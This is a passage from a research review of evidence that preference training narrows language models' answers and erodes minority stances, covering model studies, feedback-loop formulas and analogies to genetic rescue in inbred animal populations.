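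Equal influence did not preserve everything either. The effective number of classes was 3.0 with two equal groups and 5.4 with five, only about half of the original variety. Nothing in such a loop maintains classes that no group favours. Falahati and colleagues also found, in a simulation with points on a plane, that when two groups had similar favourites, a compromise between the two could replace both. In the father's case, a live-in carer might replace both the care home and the daughter's house.

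In a text experiment, GPT-2 learned from two equally influential preferences for different reply lengths. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the model's replies remained, which suggests that the model did not settle on a single compromise. But the measure does not show whether the model kept both target lengths, because a model that wrote replies of every length in between would also score highly.

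### A minority's share over several rounds

None of these studies ran several rounds of RLHF with a divided rater population and tracked the minority's share. Falahati and colleagues come close with an RLHF-style loop that uses separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. But one person can want both, whereas different people want different answers to the question about the father.

Other experiments use raters with conflicting preferences but do not repeat the training cycle. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three groups of 20 raters who prefer concise, detailed or technical replies. It keeps the language model fixed while the reward model learns, so changes in the replies cannot affect later ratings. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests reward models for minorities of 1% to 20% of raters. With a 1% minority in one dialogue dataset, its method gave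 the minority a win rate of 34%, against 33% for an existing method. These figures indicate how well a trained model serves each group, but not whether the answers the minority prefers would survive further rounds of training.

The main open question is how a changing model and a reward model that developers keep updating affect each other. If few new comparisons include a rare answer, the answer could disappear faster or its reward score could become unpredictable. New comparisons could also help preserve the answer if people who prefer it still saw a few strong examples. The image experiments cannot settle this because their simulated users scored every picture directly. They also do not show whether a language model that has stopped giving an answer by default could still give it on request after several rounds of training.

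A small language model that gives answer B 10% of the time would be enough for a first test. Researchers could use simulated raters with consistent preferences, 60% for the care home and 40% for B, and collect new votes and retrain the reward model in each of six rounds. They would run the experiment twice, once keeping the original reference model and once replacing it every round. At β = 1, the idealised formula predicts that B would end at 6.9% with the fixed reference and 0.97% with the moving one. A thousand replies from each final model would be enough to distinguish these outcomes.

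Repeating each version from the same starting point would show how much of the change was due to chance. Another version, without ratings, would show whether the model tends to smooth or concentrate its answers on its own. After every round, the researchers would record how often the model gives answer B by default and whether it can still argue for B when asked. The number of models should not be an obstacle, since Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000.

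## Observations of released models

Released models have gone through real preference training, with the raters, data and penalties their developers chose. Observing them is the most direct way to find out whether ordinary training narrows what models write. But researchers cannot change one factor at a time, and most companies publish only the finished model.

The first studies compared aligned models with less trained ones. Sorensen and colleagues cite work by Santurkar and others in which many models leaned towards the views of people who were male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. They argue, partly from their own experiments, that standard alignment might reduce distributional pluralism. Also in 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues (not the PRISM team) reported that models generalised better after RLHF than after SFT, but produced less varied outputs. These comparisons did not establish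 which training data were responsible.

### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data and a checkpoint, or stored copy of the model, after every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. All 13 come from one base model, through three lines of training.

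The Think line is trained to reason at length before it answers. Two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples. The Instruct line is trained to answer directly, and its SFT data come from more sources, including three generations of GPT. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

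The table shows how the average distance between replies to the same prompt changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

By the Vendi score, 16 replies from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct replies, compared with about 1.8 for either finished model. The Think line lost the most diversity on tasks where variety of opinion matters, with drops of 78% on prompts from PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the two teacher models, which produced all 2.3 million training examples.

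The table makes the Instruct line look simpler than it is, because its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. This stage raised diversity from 38% of the base value to 62%, and on the median task it recovered 40% of what the checkpoint had lost. Broader data can therefore restore variety after a narrow stage, though we cannot tell from the distances whether the old replies returned or the GPT models supplied new ones. DPO then removed much of the gain, whereas in the Think line it had little diversity left to remove. The figures for a stage therefore depend on the stages before it as well as on the method.

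RL-Zero kept its variety, but its models solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and their stories were no better than the base model's. Most of their rewards were for mathematics, code and following instructions, so the models were rarely rewarded for favouring one stance over another.

### Fewer errors or fewer views

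Some loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 replies, then between only the correct ones. Suppose training lowers the first figure from 0.30 to 0.10 and the second from 0.20 to 0.10 (invented numbers). Half of the drop then persists among correct answers and counts as real narrowing.

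The real share was 83% on a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Whether training removes errors or alternatives therefore depends on the task.

The method does not work for PRISM, which has no list of correct answers. A language model judge preferred the finished models' replies there to the base model's more than 80% of the time, so poor replies probably made up part of the 78% loss. In another measure, a classifier found that the Think model's replies on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while the Instruct model's did not. The Think line may therefore have kept opposing stances in more uniform language, but Karouzos and colleagues could not rule out that it was incoherent.

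A better test for questions like the one about the father would have judges discard incompetent replies regardless of stance, then compare the stances of the rest. If answer B made up 10% of the competent replies before training and 2% after, the removal of errors could not explain the drop.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that models have become alike. They sampled 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. The study covers more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

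Some replies shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When plotted, replies to a request for a metaphor about time formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each reply in a set and compared the ratings with reward models' scores. The scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating when people disagreed or when the replies were about equally good. This suggests that reward models favour some equally good answers over others, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because correlations shrink when replies vary less in quality, even if the reward model's errors stay the same size.

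### One river and a long tail

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the study in September 2026 and found that it lacked a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had set the similarity of replies to one request against that of replies to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Almost any writer who stays on topic would exceed that. (Their own text calls the figure only a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline", although Schaeffer and colleagues quote a more strongly worded version.)

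A stricter comparison uses replies to the same request that express different ideas, for example that time is a river and that time is a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering the replies and by having a language model label their ideas. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two replies share an idea.

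The replies also did not support the claim that the metaphors formed two groups. In 2,150 of the original replies, from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% compared it to a thief, and 3.3% used weaving. Labelling identified 144 different comparisons in all. A newer set of 15 models used the river in 80.5% of replies. Both pools had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which made it a favourable example for the original claim.

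This criticism does not explain away all of the concentration. Pairs of replies in the original study had similarity scores above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and the dominance of the river metaphor for time does not depend on those scores. It is unclear whether that dominance is abnormal, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of them and left them out.

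Developers can find rare answers in models' output and make them more common, as long as the models still produce them occasionally. If models produced only two ideas, developers would have to change the models to get a third.

How easily they can do so depends on where the rare answers survive. Of the 37 comparisons in the newer set, 26 appeared only in replies that offered a list of metaphors, mostly from the five list-making models mentioned earlier. An answer that a model still gives 1% of the time can be recovered from that model, since about 300 replies have a 95% chance of including it. An answer that survives only in another company's model has to be brought in from outside.

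### A comparison with people

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, which avoided the need for similarity scores. The prompts named 96 categories, such as trees, tools and virtues, and 105 models answered each one eight times. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

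Parikh compared the models' answers in 20 categories with published records of what people name first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. When naming a fruit, 14% of people said orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange.

The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, whereas each model gave one word. The people's answers varied less in one category, where 66% named their own country while the models' answers were split among Japan, France and Canada. Still, the comparison shows that people's answers varied much more overall, which the Hivemind study did not show.

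Every model has learned what an orange is, so the models retain the missing answers but don't give them. Asking for something unusual increased variety but also produced a new common answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

Parikh also tested checkpoints from open models. In a larger Olmo model, agreement with the most common answer rose from 23% to 54% during SFT and barely changed afterwards. The base model had already ranked that answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, and SFT did not change this figure. Much of the increase therefore came from strengthening an existing preference.

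The base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word occurred in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of them, a simulated tool for picking random words returned it more often than any other word. Parikh treats the link between these examples and the model's answers as a correlation. If it is causal, a quirk in a small part of the synthetic data became the model's most common answer without any rater preferring it. Later training stages cut its share to 2%.

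### From one release to the next

None of this establishes that models narrow further with each release. Parikh looked for such a trend in six model families by scoring how rare each model's answers were among all the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means an answer is half as common among the other models. The table gives the scores for selected releases in order of release.

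| Family | Early release | Middle release | Recent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06 | GPT-5.5: 1.28 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11 | 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | 3.8 Flash: 1.20 |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82 | 4.5: 1.17 | 4.7: 1.20 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98 | 3 235B: 1.25 | 3.8 2.4T: 1.20 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29 | Opus 4.5: 1.00 | Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61 | V3.2: 3.23 | V4 Pro: 1.81 |

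Four families became more conventional. Claude did too at first, but several later releases moved away from the consensus, while others, such as Fable 5.1 at 1.30, stayed near it. When Parikh compared small models only with small models and flagships only with flagships, the decline across the six families was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The DeepSeek case is the most useful of the six because V3.2 descends from V3-0324 through further training, without a new pre-training run. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. For example, V3.2's answers for languages included Esperanto and Swahili. Later training can therefore widen a model's answers as well as narrow them. Most of the widening was in the spread of sampled answers, since the gap between the two models shrank when each gave its most probable answer.

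The score measures a model's agreement with other models, not the variety in its own answers. For example, Claude Fable 5 gave an unusual answer, gouda, all eight times it was asked to name a cheese.

The same distinction applies to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which studied 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared models from different companies that came out at about the same time. The average distance between their replies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on a task that asks for original uses of everyday objects, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from the Hivemind study. The direction was the same in all 1,000 repetitions, which used different models to represent each company.

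Models can become more alike without any of them losing variety. Suppose one model always recommends a care home for the father and another always recommends the daughter's house. If they are trained on each other's answers until both give each answer half the time, they become alike and each becomes more varied. Geneticists see the same effect when migration connects two populations. Patel and colleagues collected only one reply per prompt from each model, so they could not measure variety within a model. They also could not account for models trained on one another's output, and their embedding distances share the weaknesses that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

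Studies disagree about whether models' writing is becoming more or less varied. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), models wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines. Newer models wrote less varied text than older ones, while journalists' own paragraphs were about as varied in grammar and types of word in 2025 as in 2023. But the older models were base models that continued a text, and the newer ones were assistants that followed instructions, so the result may reflect the type of model rather than its age. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that models from 2026 used notably larger vocabularies than models from 2024.

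Models' political answers have changed between releases without a steady direction. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how evenly models treated politically opposed requests. GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-5 65%, GPT-5.2 43% and GPT-5.5 57%, and Grok's scores rose and fell similarly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one update apparently made OpenAI's main model more neutral. A more neutral model could be presenting both sides or have stopped presenting either, which would have opposite implications for a minority view.

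*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 no longer adapted its answers to liberal users, as the earlier release had, but still adapted them to conservative users. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, the two releases averaged 5.10 and 4.72. A developer who checked only this average would have seen little difference, even though the treatment of liberal users had changed considerably.

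These studies show that released models differ, but none tracked the share of each stance on a contested question across several versions of one model family. The best evidence about successive versions therefore concerns trees, cheeses and political balance, and we can only infer from it what happened to minority values.

### Do users' own ideas narrow?

Narrowing could also affect the people who supply prompts and ratings. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. This feedback loop is the real-world counterpart of the mathematical models in which people's tastes shift towards the model's output.

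The researchers looked for signs of it in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in users' messages, then arranged these in a tree from general to specific. They mainly measured how far apart two random concepts were in the tree, and focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

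Over the whole period, diversity on these topics fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from three dates when the site replaced one version of a model with another. Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which tests whether the slope of a trend changes abruptly at a given date. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend suggests that something on that day caused it. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three dates. For the last date, however, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant downward turn, and one turned upwards.

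New versions may simply attract different people, so the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for identity, language, time and several other factors. All six measures suggested a fall in diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

Even a real bend in the trend would not show what caused it. A new version that is better at programming, or that answers political questions more briefly, could change what people type without having learned anything from them. Qiu and colleagues did not observe what OpenAI trained each version on, and they assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. Four months of GPT-4 data are also missing. They call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised trials, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users.

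Users' messages are also a poor guide to their beliefs. Someone may ask only about care homes because the model's earlier answer was useful, and still think that families should look after their parents. But whatever users believe, if fewer of them mention the daughter's house, fewer prompts elicit answer B, and the next round of training contains fewer examples that could preserve it.

A simulation in the same paper gives weaker support. A hundred simulated people repeatedly consulted an adviser who could see everyone's opinions, and on all four topics their views ended up near one extreme. GPT-4.1 nano played both the people and the adviser, so the result may reflect that model's behaviour more than that of human users.

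### Uncertain ancestry

Successive versions of a model are not necessarily trained from one another. Companies can change the base model, the data, the raters and the training method at the same time, and they may also start a new model from scratch or train it on a competitor's output. In most families, outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. A decline from one release to the next could come from selection by raters, a teacher model with less varied output, a different mix of pre-training text or a smaller model sold under a similar name. The training lineage of Olmo 3 is public, but each line of training was run only once, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the data from chance.

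Product settings add to the difficulty. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that what users interact with now includes tools, safety tuning and routing between models. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning settings than with reasoning switched off. A company could therefore make its models' answers more uniform by changing a default, without retraining. Karouzos and colleagues found no such effect when they suppressed reasoning in the Olmo models. However, they forced those models into a format they had not been trained for, and measured the spread of answers rather than agreement with other models.

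Observations of released models have so far been too coarse to detect the loss of rare answers. The table shows the chance of missing an answer that a model gives 1% of the time, assuming the sampling settings do not make it even rarer.

| Study | Replies per model and prompt | Chance of missing a 1% answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 50 | 61% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | 16 | 85% |
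| Parikh (main survey) | 8 | 92% |
| Patel and colleagues | 1 | 99% |

Outsiders cannot always repeat a comparison, because providers withdraw older models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, but providers withdrew two of them before the team could check a second wording of its prompt. Developers, however, could ask every version they have stored the same contested questions and collect several hundred replies from each. To find out why a stance became less common, they would still have to repeat a stage of training with only one thing changed.

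## Remedies that bring rare variants back

Developers can try to restore a stance that has become rare or vanished. Conservation workers do something similar when they bring animals from elsewhere into small, inbred populations. This is called genetic rescue when the newcomers' alleles make the population healthier. The animal evidence suggests how many newcomers a population needs and how long the benefit lasts, but models have to be tested separately.

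### Eight pumas from Texas

By the early 1990s, fewer than 30 Florida panthers remained, more than 1,000 kilometres from the nearest other pumas. Many had kinked tails, heart defects or undescended testicles. In 1995, wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas in southern Florida. *Multi-generational benefits of genetic rescue* (Onorato, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,192 panthers examined over 40 years. The table compares animals born before the release with groups born at various times after it.

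| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size | 2.7 | 62.1 |
| Heterozygosity | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Alleles per locus, corrected for sample size | 3.30 | 4.31 |
| Panthers with kinked tails | 85% | 22% |
| Males with undescended testicles | 55% | 7% |

The Florida panther population grew more than fivefold after the release. Managers had aimed for 20% Texas ancestry, but the share reached 44% to 52%, raising the question of whether Texas alleles were replacing the local ones. Aguilar-Gómez, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic rescue of Florida panthers reduced homozygosity*, sequenced 29 panthers from after the release and found no part of the genome where Texas DNA had completely replaced Florida DNA.

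Researchers attribute the panthers' health benefits from Texas ancestry to higher heterozygosity. Many harmful alleles are recessive, so a second, different copy of the gene masks them. A language model has no second copy, so this benefit has no obvious counterpart in training. Selection also favoured the panthers' Texas ancestry, because kittens with more of it survived better. When developers reintroduce a minority stance into preference training, selection usually works against it, because raters prefer its rivals.

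### How long a rescue lasts

Crossing with outsiders has helped many inbred populations besides the panthers. Frankham (2015), in *Genetic rescue of small inbred populations*, found benefits in 92.9% of 156 cases. The median gain in fitness (survival and fertility combined) was 148% in stressful environments and 45% in benign ones. Frankham included only crosses with a low risk of outbreeding depression, in which the offspring of distantly related parents do worse than those of local pairs. A commentary, *Genetic rescue* (2015), asks whether the underlying studies could have detected harm that appears late. Long-term evidence is scarce. Clarke, Smith and Cullingham, in *Genetic rescue leads to higher fitness as a result of increased heterozygosity*, found only 19 studies of genetic rescue. In those studies, higher heterozygosity was associated with higher fitness up to the third generation.

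The benefits of a single introduction can fade. In 2010 and 2011, three male Arctic foxes from a Norwegian breeding programme wandered into a small Swedish population. Lotsander, Hasselgren and colleagues (2021), in *Low Persistence of Genetic Rescue Across Generations in the Arctic Fox*, report that average inbreeding fell by 38% within a year and then rose most of the way back. The immigrants' grandchildren and great-grandchildren survived no better than native foxes. But much of the gain in rare alleles lasted, which is the more relevant result for minority stances. The number of alleles with a frequency of 5% or less rose from 10 to 22 and was still 17 several years later.

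The panthers' gains may not be permanent either. In simulations by Aguilar-Gómez and colleagues, fitness dropped again within 20 generations because the population stayed small. *Genetic Rescue* (Beheregaray, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar forecast for lynx in the Dinaric mountains, where inbreeding is likely to return to critical levels within 45 years of the latest releases.

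Reintroducing rare variants from a narrow source can worsen the loss of diversity. One wolf reached Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior, in 1997 and fathered 34 offspring. According to *Strongly deleterious mutations are a primary determinant of extinction risk*, intense inbreeding among his descendants may have caused the population's collapse, and only two wolves remained in 2018. Developers who took all their new examples from one prolific writer or one teacher model would run a similar risk, because a single source can bring back one minority view and crowd out several others.

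A population can also become more likely to survive without becoming more varied. In *A Test of the Long‐Term Efficiency of Genetic Rescue With Drosophila melanogaster*, Pérez‐Pereira, Kleinman‐Ruiz and colleagues (2025) kept lines of eight fruit flies for 33 generations. Adding one male from a large population in each of two generations made extinction less likely, but the one rescued line they sequenced had less genetic diversity than the one untreated line. With only one line of each kind, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to measure a model's variety directly instead of inferring it from the model's general quality.

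### One migrant per generation

Sewall Wright's calculations from 1931 led to a rule of thumb that a population needs one migrant per generation, whatever its size. Schwartz and Mills (2005), in *Gene flow after inbreeding leads to higher survival in deer mice*, give the range as one to ten. They cite the American recovery plan for grizzly bears, which recommended that one new animal enter the breeding population each generation. Laikre (2016) notes that European Union guidance on wolves relied on the same rule.

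Population size drops out because two effects cancel. In a population ten times as large, one migrant is a tenth as large a share, but drift is also ten times weaker.

The cancellation fails when the effective population size is much smaller than the number of animals, because drift stays strong while each migrant's share shrinks. In *Migration and inbreeding* (2001), Vucetich and Waite calculate that if the effective size is a tenth of the actual size, the number of migrants needed to hold inbreeding at a given level doubles from four to eight as the population grows from 9 to 60 animals. Fluctuating population sizes cause the same problem. *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management* (2000), also by Vucetich and Waite, examined 44 animal populations and found that about 60% needed more than ten immigrants per generation and about 25% needed more than twenty.

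In *Reconsidering the management paradigm of fragmented populations*, Kolodny, McLaren and colleagues object to the goal of making each population more varied through migration. Migration also makes the populations more alike, so alleles that only one of them carries may disappear from the species. Similarly, if every developer added the same human-written dataset, each model might gain stances, but the models as a group might lose some.

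### Real data as immigration

Real data can have the same effect in training as migrants have in a population. Suppose each round's training set contains n replies from the previous model and m real examples drawn from a fixed source with heterozygosity H\*. As before, the new model copies the proportions in its training set, and no stance has an advantage.

The long-run variety follows from tracing two random replies back to the training examples they came from. With probability 1/(n + m), both come from the same example and agree. If they come from two different model-written examples, they differ with probability H, the heterozygosity of the previous model. If at least one comes from a real example, they differ with probability H\* on average, because in the long run the model's average proportions match the source's. Setting the heterozygosity after the round equal to that before it gives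 the formula that Gilestro reports:

H = H\* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, this is close to

H = H\* × 2m / (2m + 1)

and n has disappeared. One real example per round keeps two thirds of the source's heterozygosity and ten keep 95%, whether the model contributes two hundred replies or two million. What matters is the count of real examples, not their share. The curve has no threshold at which a lineage becomes safe, so any recommended percentage reflects a choice about how much variety to keep.

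The formula was accurate to within 0.5% in Gilestro's simulations, but less accurate for trained networks. Real data reduced the losses in every network, but in a recurrent network the benefit kept growing over the whole range tested instead of levelling off early. The image generator described earlier needed about 10% real data to get the same benefit as 5% gave in the simulation.

Evidence from outside these experiments also gives some support to the importance of counts. Gilestro cites work in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest saw about twenty times more data than the smallest. But that behaviour didn't have to compete with another response, as a minority stance does with the majority's answer to the same prompt.

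The biologists' criticism applies here too. If near-duplicates reduce the effective population size to n_e, the variety kept is roughly

2m(n_e/n) / [2m(n_e/n) + 1]

With 10,000 replies and an effective size of 200, ten real examples keep about 29% of the heterozygosity, and about 500 are needed to keep 95%. Developers therefore need to estimate the effective size before relying on a particular number of real examples.

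The formula also describes where variety settles, which can take a very long time. To bring back a stance that has already vanished, the share of real data matters after all. If real examples make up a share g of every round, the stance's expected share after k rounds is

(share in the source) × [1 − (1 − g)^k]

A lost stance regains about 26% of its original share in six rounds when 5% of the data is real, but only 0.6% when ten of 10,000 examples are real.

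### Enough data for one particular view

Heterozygosity depends mainly on common stances, so keeping 95% of it guarantees little to a rare one. A view with frequency p appears at least once among m real examples with probability

1 − e^(−mp)

Suppose one person in 500 would have the father join a shared house run by friends. A sample of ten real answers to the question has about a 2% chance of including this view. With 500 answers the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500. Even then the view can be lost, because a single copy in a large training set can easily be missing from the next model's sample. Gilestro therefore treats 1,500 as a minimum for every round.

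The 1,500 examples must also be relevant to the question. Gilestro divided 1,000 simulated items into ten topics and compared two ways of distributing the same amount of real data. Data aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while data spread evenly over all ten preserved 7%. The formula for a single view predicts nearly the same gap. If the full amount of data gives a rare item a 50% chance of appearing, a tenth of that amount gives it a chance of 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 6.7%. A large general collection of human writing may therefore do little to preserve a particular minority view.

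These numbers apply when developers collect answers at random. A random sample of 1,500 people contains on average three who hold the view, but developers who know where to find such people could recruit three directly. Answers collected this way don't reflect how common each view is, and they can't include views that nobody thought to look for.

### Real data against selection

All of these formulas leave out raters. To include them, take answer B, which recommends that the father move in with his daughter. Ten per cent of people would give this answer themselves, and it loses to the care home by 60 to 40 in comparisons. Preference training at β = 1, with the reference model renewed every round, multiplies the odds of B by 2/3. If its share is x beforehand, it is

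(2x/3) / (1 − x/3)

afterwards. Suppose 5% of the next training set is real data, in which B has its 10% share, and the rest comes from the trained model. This is the update that Wei and colleagues use for a very large number of candidates, here with fixed tastes. B's share stops changing when the gain from real data equals the loss from selection:

x = 0.95 × (2x/3) / (1 − x/3) + 0.05 × 0.10

The solution is x = 0.0137, so B settles at about 1.4%. Geneticists call such a state migration-selection balance. While B is rare, the term x/3 is negligible, and for a real-data share g, a frequency p\* in the real data and a factor w by which selection multiplies the odds, the balance is approximately

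x = g·p\* / [1 − (1 − g)w]

The table gives the exact balance for B. At β = 0.1, the factor w falls from 0.67 to 0.017.

| Real data per round | Balance at β = 1 | Balance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 5.0% |

Under selection, B's frequency depends on the proportion of real data rather than the number of real examples, as long as samples are large enough that chance has little effect. Ten real examples among 10,000 would preserve 95% of heterozygosity against drift, but under selection they would hold B at only about 0.03%. At β = 0.1, selection removes nearly all of B in every round, leaving little more than the latest real data added.

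The table shows the mixture right after developers add the real data. Developers usually do supervised fine-tuning on that mixture first and preference training second, so the released model has gone through another round of selection. With 5% real data, users would see B in 0.9% of replies at β = 1 and in about one reply in 11,000 at β = 0.1. Human-written examples in the fine-tuning data can therefore look like a safeguard in a technical report but have hardly any effect on the released model.

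Changing what the real data contain is more efficient than adding more of the same. At β = 1, 5% real data would hold B at 10% if 69% of the real examples on this question recommended it. At β = 0.1, 5% real data would be too little even if every real example recommended B, because those examples would need to make up nearly 10% of the training set. These figures assume training to the optimum. They mainly show that a formula for drift is the wrong way to set the real-data budget when raters consistently disfavour a view. Meeting the stability thresholds in the earlier theorems does not ensure that B survives either, since a loop can settle reliably on a state in which B is almost absent.

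Continuing to add real data matters for the same reason. If developers restored B to 10% once and then stopped, selection would reduce B again.

### Newcomers that do not fit

Outbreeding depression is the main biological argument against rescue. In Czechoslovakia, fertile hybrids from one introduction gave birth too early in the year, and the whole population died out. The effect can depend on small differences in ancestry. *Outbreeding depression and breeding system evolution in small, remnant populations* reports that crossing remnant primrose populations reduced fitness in one group of plants but not in a closely related group. Beheregaray and colleagues conclude that outbreeding depression is rarer and usually milder than the harm from inbreeding.

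Some newcomers fail to breed with the existing population. After repeated releases of Macquarie perch, an endangered Australian fish, monitoring found very little mixing between the released fish and the residents. Human-written examples could fail similarly if their style differs so much from the model's own replies that the reward model scores them poorly. *Does genetic rescue disrupt local adaptation?*, a beetle experiment, found that by the third generation, newcomers already adapted to the local temperature improved productivity more than unadapted ones. By analogy, developers might rewrite answer B in the model's usual format before training on it, then compare how well the rewritten and original versions survive.

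### Merging with an ancestor

Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights. Gilestro tested this in the earlier six-generation experiment, in which small language models learned a new skill in each generation and reviewed their old ones. Some lineages then merged with another lineage of the same generation, some with their own ancestor from three generations back, and some never merged. The scores are average accuracy on all six skills at the end of the experiment.

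| Merging policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Always merge with an ancestor | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a contemporary | 0.27 |

Ancestors were much better partners than contemporaries in all three repetitions. Gilestro explains that an ancestor lacks its descendant's latest skills but learned nothing differently, while another lineage may have learned some things in a conflicting way. For example, two of the tasks required "yes/no" and "1/2" as answers to similar questions. Such conflicts are only part of the explanation, because moving the conflicting tasks to earlier or later generations did not change when the collapse happened.

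The result supports merging less strongly than the gap between 0.66 and 0.27 suggests. Lineages that never merged did even better, since review had already protected their old skills. The tasks also had correct answers, whereas a merge meant to recover answer B would combine two models because they answer the same question differently. Such differences caused the most damage elsewhere in the study. When Gilestro taught two models opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list without specifying the direction, the merged model scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on those requests, while each parent scored at least 0.23.

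Before merging two models, developers can check for likely problems by asking both the same questions. Across 39 pairs, the share of questions on which the models disagreed predicted the loss from merging moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.45), while the distance between their weights showed no detectable relationship with it. This creates a dilemma for restoring contested views, because more disagreement predicts a larger loss, but a model that agrees with the other on everything can't supply a view the other lacks.

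### Combining an old model with a new one

One can combine the models' outputs instead of merging their weights. The simplest method runs the aligned model alongside the base model or an early checkpoint and picks one at random for each reply. If the earlier model produces B 10% of the time and the aligned model 0.19%, choosing each with equal probability produces B 5.1% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on how either network works.

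A finer method combines the probabilities themselves:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_old(y)^(1 − λ) · π_new(y)^λ

where λ is the weight of the aligned model. If the old model was the reference and training reached its optimum, the odds formula gives

odds of B = old odds × exp( λ · (r(B) − r(A)) / β )

The combination has the same effect as training with a penalty of β/λ, so developers could weaken past selection without retraining. But it retains less of B than random choice does. At β = 0.1 and equal weights, B's share is 1.4%, because multiplying probabilities makes an answer rare if either model gives it a very low probability. In practice, programs combine the models token by token, which only approximates this formula for whole replies.

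Both methods also bring back the old model's faults. In the Olmo comparison, a judge usually preferred the finished models' replies to the base model's. Developers could instead let the old model choose the stance and have the new model write the reply. This works only if the new model can still argue for B on request, an ability that the recognition training described earlier may restore.

### What an archive can preserve

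Seed banks store seeds for decades so that growers can replant a variety after it has disappeared from the fields. Captive animals sometimes serve the same purpose. Beheregaray and colleagues describe a study of Arabian leopards, of which about 120 live in the wild and 64 in captivity. The captive leopards carried genetic variation that researchers did not detect in the wild, and simulations suggested that releasing only a few would best balance the benefits and risks.

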